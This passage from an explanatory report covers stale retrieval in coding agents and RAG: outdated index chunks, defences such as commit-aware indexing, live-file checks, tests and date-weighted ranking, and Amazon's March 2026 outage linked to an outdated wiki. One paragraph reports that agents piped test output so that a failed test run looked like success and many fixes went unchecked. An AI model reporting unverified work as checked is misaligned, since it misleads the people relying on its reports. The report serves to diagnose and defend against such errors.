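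Xu and Wu suggest that this happens because the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority. If so, an agent may be more likely to drop an old search result than an old instruction, since search results are normally tool output too. Weng and colleagues put their snippets into the user's message with an instruction to use them, which probably made the models follow the snippets more closely.

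The clearest evidence that old guidance can be worse than none comes from *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026). As Mehtiyev and colleagues summarize it, agents chose the better implementation in every decision when a written standard recommended it, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when the standard recommended the worse one.

Nobody seems to have measured how many vector indexes are out of date. For instruction files, Xu and Wu cite a rough figure from a check of 356 public repositories, in which 23% had files flagged for referring to code that no longer exists.

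### Why similarity scores can't detect old code

The three-argument version of `_nullpager` was the right search result until the Click commit replaced it. The text of that old version stayed the same, so its embedding did too. Training can't make the vector show whether someone has since edited the function.

If the index holds only the old version, a minimum score can't filter it out. The old and current versions share a name, a purpose and most of their words, so they would score almost the same.

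If the index holds both versions, their scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. When Kapoor and Khan compared working functions with their broken near-copies, the highest-scoring broken copy typically beat the working function by 0.002 in cosine similarity. The size of the edit, from one character to more than 20, made no real difference. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, Farhad and Dass (2026) found an average similarity of 0.999 between C and C++ functions before and after a security patch. They used CodeBERT, an old model that may give high scores to most pairs of functions, so the figure would mean more with a comparison to unrelated code.

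The query can even match the old version better. Code completion tools often search with the code around the cursor, which still uses the old arguments during a half-finished change. A query that mentions `generator` is then slightly closer to the version of `_nullpager` that has that argument.

Because the old and new versions score close together, a search that returns ten chunks will usually return both if both are in the index. The models in Weng and colleagues' experiment did much better with both versions than with the old one alone, so an index that holds only old code is more dangerous than one that holds several versions.

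Any information about a text's age has to come from data stored beside its vector. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites VersionRAG, a system that records how documents replace one another. VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of a set of questions about versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

### Defences, applied to the Click sample

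**Commit-aware indexing** stores the commit that each chunk came from. This would catch the error in the sample because the tool could detect that the three-argument `_nullpager` came from an earlier commit than the one the developer is working on, then reject the chunk or fetch the current text.

The check fails if the developer has edited the function but not committed the change, because the project is still on the commit that was indexed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents that start from the same commit and make different edits. Comparing a hash of the file catches these edits as well. Hashing every file in a large repository for each query may be too slow, but a tool needs to check only the files its results came from, so ten chunks require at most ten hashes. The tool also has to apply the check to saved search results, or a cache can keep returning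 the old function after the index is updated.

Rejecting an old chunk doesn't give the agent the current code, and a warning may not be enough. The search tool in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) flags stale results for the agent. When Liu and colleagues told agents that a file had changed, GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only two of the eight where it saw the alert and didn't reread the file. Tools should therefore replace old text where they can, instead of only flagging it.

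**Reading the live file** before writing the call also works in the sample. The agent treats the search result as a pointer, runs grep for `def _nullpager(` and sees two parameters. If someone had renamed the function, grep would find nothing, which is also a useful warning. The agent should do this shortly before the edit, because what it read an hour ago may be out of date too. Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, updates file contents in the agent's context when the file changes, and with it all three models answered all 40 questions. Concord detected only edits made through one tool, and it doesn't revise a plan the agent has already based on the old text.

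Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow existing code when the documentation disagrees with it. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4% to 91%. This would help less with the Click sample, because an old chunk looks like existing code, and the agent would still have to open the file to find out that it isn't.

**Type checks** compare the finished call with the current definition. Without running the code, a type checker would report that `_nullpager` takes two arguments and the call passes three. However, mypy, a common Python type checker, skips the bodies of functions without type annotations by default, and `invoke_target` has none. A type checker also can't help when a function keeps its parameters but changes its meaning, for example by taking a price in cents instead of dollars.

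**Tests** catch the error if one calls `invoke_target` with the real helper, because Python then raises an error. But `_nullpager` is a last resort, so an ordinary run may never reach it. If a test replaces the helper with a stand-in object, the stand-in would usually accept three arguments and the test would miss the error.

The tests also have to run. In the pyflow experiment, the old command found no tests and the test program reported an error, but the agents had piped its output through another command to shorten it, so the shell reported only that second command's success. In 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the old command, the first check after the fix ran no tests.

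Tests can become outdated too. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes a change to one method of jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. Some tests failed immediately, while others kept passing even though they no longer checked the behaviour they were written for.

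## Amazon, March 2026: an engineer follows advice drawn from an outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in about a week. Amazon says that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki page. In the experiments on old repository code, models repeated whatever version of a function they received. Here, a person acted on the answer, and customers were affected. Little public information is available, though, and Amazon disputes much of the press coverage.

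### The outages and the dispute

According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon's site had four severe incidents in a single week. In one of them, on Thursday 5 March, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. More than 22,000 people reported these problems on the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

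Both articles relay reporting by the Financial Times on internal documents. One document, written for a meeting on 10 March, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each did widespread damage. It named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. CNBC also obtained internal documents, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in critical systems.

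Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. It attributed that one outage to a user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools, and said that its cloud business, AWS, was not involved.

Amazon's reply and the internal document contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because the reply covers one week's outages while the document described a trend over several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without including any AI-written code, as when an engineer changes a system on an AI tool's advice.

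The dispute over approvals may also be partly about wording. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, during which two people must review each change. As reported, this rule covers everyone's changes, with or without AI, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI. An Amazon spokesperson also told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for every AI-assisted change (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*).

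The accounts differ on whether AI tools contributed to the earlier incidents. Amazon had a strong interest in denying that they did, since it was investing heavily in AI and encouraging its engineers to use it. But the deleted reference could have been a mistake that someone corrected, and nobody outside the company can check.

It is also unclear which outage involved the wiki. According to documents cited by NDTV, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly to blame for an incident on 2 March, when wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents attribute the six-hour outage on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved an AI tool, the wiki incident was probably the one on 2 March, but Amazon hasn't confirmed this.

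Amazon also hasn't published what the wiki page said, how old it was, whether the engineer opened it, or how the tool found it. The tool could have used vector search or text search, or the engineer could have given it a link.

### Why re-indexing would not have helped

Suppose the hypothetical web shop's wiki has a 2023 page stating that the refund queue handles only refunds and is safe to pause during maintenance. In 2025, a team starts sending new orders through the same queue, and nobody edits the page. An engineer asks the assistant whether it is safe to pause the queue. The assistant finds the page and says yes, the engineer pauses the queue, and the shop stops processing orders.

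The index in this example is up to date, but the wiki page itself is outdated. The indexed copy matches the live page, so comparing hashes finds no difference and rebuilding the index produces the same vector. An assistant that used grep or opened the live page would read the same false sentence, and an answer based on that sentence would still pass a citation check.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary on the outages, calls the error a "wiki hallucination" and says the agent misinterpreted the documentation. Amazon said only that the tool "inferred" the advice from the wiki. This could mean the tool repeated a false instruction, as in the example, or drew a conclusion the page didn't support. A better model might have avoided the second mistake, but it would have needed another source of information to avoid the first.

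### How common outdated documentation is

Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, searched more than 3,000 GitHub projects for documentation that mentions deleted code. Their program collected the names of functions, variables and other code elements from each project's README and wiki. It flagged names that were in the code when the document was last updated but no longer are.

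Among the most popular projects, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference at the time, and 82.3% had contained one at some point. These references typically stayed wrong for years. For example, a developer renamed a setting in Google's logging library glog in June 2018, but a wiki page with installation instructions kept the old name. The maintainer deleted the page after Tan and colleagues reported it.

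The method misses pages like the one about the refund queue, where every name still exists but the statement is false. It can also flag names wrongly, since it only matches text. The true share of projects with some outdated documentation is probably well above 28.9%.

Internal wikis may be worse, because they have no outside readers to report mistakes. The closest public example is ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN, whose internal wiki grew from about 7,000 pages in 2010 to more than 35,000. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant built on this material, acknowledges that much of it is outdated because people seldom revise or retire pages after their authors move on. The developers included the wiki anyway because it is the experiment's largest body of documentation, and excluding it would have prevented many right answers as well as many wrong ones.

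### Dates and owners

The earliest way to prevent the error is to keep the page up to date. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Maintaining existing documentation*, a technical writer's guide, recommends giving each set of documents an owner who must review it periodically, and recording the date of the last review. In the web shop, an owner reviewing the page in 2025 might have known about the new orders. A company could also set an expiry date, after which the assistant stops using a page until its owner confirms it. This would exclude some correct pages too, so labelling expired pages as unreviewed may be better where the wiki is the only source.

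A review date is more useful than the date of the last edit. Someone who fixes a spelling mistake on the refund page makes it look current without checking whether the queue is still safe to pause.

Periodic reviews also leave long gaps. Google reports that its most successful documentation efforts treated documents like code and made them part of engineers' normal work. The team that changed the queue would then update the page in the same change, and a reviewer could ask for the update if the team forgot. GitHub makes this harder for wikis because it stores a project's wiki in a separate repository from its code.

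A program can catch some of the changes that people forget to document. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project whose coding agents rely on written specifications. One specification for combat still listed data fields that the developers had replaced, so an agent connected the damage calculations to the old system. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. The project now has a program that records which source files belong to which specification and warns the agent at the start of a session if the files have changed but the specification hasn't. For the web shop, such a program would need a link between the wiki page and the code that sends orders to the queue, which nobody writing about refunds in 2023 would have thought to add.

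### Ranking by date

A search can also take age into account. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) gives a simple formula:

score = 0.7 × cosine similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The second term is 0.3 for a new document and halves every 14 days. Suppose the two-year-old page about the refund queue has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the engineer's question, and a week-old note about sending orders through the queue has a similarity of 0.70.

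- Old page: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56
- New note: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.70

The note now ranks first, although the old page is more similar to the question. But an unrelated page written today, with a similarity of only 0.45, scores 0.62 and also beats the old page. This is a bad result if the old page is still correct, as many old pages are. If the program uses the edit date and someone fixed a spelling mistake on the old page yesterday, that page scores 0.85 and ranks first again.

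The 14-day half-life suits news better than a wiki, where a page can stay correct for years. A one-year half-life would be more sensible, but no setting helps if the outdated page is the only one on the subject.

Dates can also mislead if they record the wrong event. One method tested in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) sorts results by when the system took in each text. With such a method, re-indexing an outdated page could make it look new. According to the paper, sorting by date can push relevant text down, and a model told to prefer recent text can still choose the wrong value.

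The measured benefits of date-aware retrieval depend heavily on the documents. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks texts by the period in which a rule applies instead of by age. If a question concerns 2020 and a rule was in force from 2018 to 2021, the distance between them is zero. Outside that period, the distance grows with the time to the nearer end. This matters for rules such as a university's graduation requirements. Students who enrolled before a change may still follow the old version, so the newest document gives them the wrong answer. The method raised NDCG@10 by up to 28.6% over ordinary retrieval.

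A language model wrote the 12,000 test questions, and every date needed to answer them was available. Nam and colleagues report that four of five older test sets supply only 4 to 30% of the dates their questions need. A typical wiki page doesn't say when its advice is valid, and whoever wrote the refund page couldn't have known when it would go out of date.

*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) compared a fixed window of two years either side of the date in question with a system that adjusts the window to the question's wording. On 193 questions, the adjustable system got 76.2% exactly right and the fixed window 68.4%. On two other sets, the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Most of the gains came from other parts of the system, such as how it selected sentences, so the results provide little evidence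 that adjusting the date window helps.

Current models can often reject an old page if they also have the right one. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 144 questions whose answers change over time. It answered 70.8% correctly with only the right documents and 64.6% when it also had outdated ones. Ranking the documents by similarity and date before answering didn't help. The model then scored 62.5%, three fewer correct answers than without the ranking.

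The model did much worse when the mixture also included pages on slightly different subjects, old pages with new dates, and invented claims. It scored 43.1%, or 34.0% with the web addresses hidden. Models also relied on the dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the outdated and correct documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. An assistant can therefore make good use of dates, but a wiki with wrong dates may be worse than one without dates.

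### From the answer to the change

An assistant that names its source and the date of the last review gives the engineer a reason to doubt the answer. "A page last reviewed in March 2023 says it is safe to pause the queue" is easier to question than "Yes, it is safe to pause the queue," which sounds like a current fact. Wharton's commentary also recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. Someone who reads the page directly may also notice signs of its age that a fluent summary leaves out, such as an old screenshot or the name of a colleague who left. However, an engineer in a hurry may ignore the review date.

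A check against the live system is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's documentation. In the web shop, the engineer or the assistant could list the programs that currently send messages to the queue and find the order service among them. An instruction like Xu and Wu's, to follow the code when the documentation disagrees, would only help if the assistant looked at the code. Developers can require the live check for questions that lead to a change in a live system and skip it for questions such as why a team chose a particular database, where the wiki may be the only record.

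The last protection is to limit how much one mistake can affect. The engineer could pause the queue for 1% of customers, watch the number of completed orders for ten minutes, and continue only if it doesn't fall. This works whether the bad advice came from an AI tool, an old page or a colleague, which supports Amazon's point that its systems let the error spread too far. But the AI tool is still relevant, despite Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because by the company's own account the engineer was following the tool's advice.

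Amazon reportedly required reviews by two people during the 90 days. These reviews are less certain to catch this kind of error than a program that stops a change when orders fall, because the program doesn't use the wiki. A reviewer who consults the same wiki, or asks the same assistant, may find the same page and approve the change.
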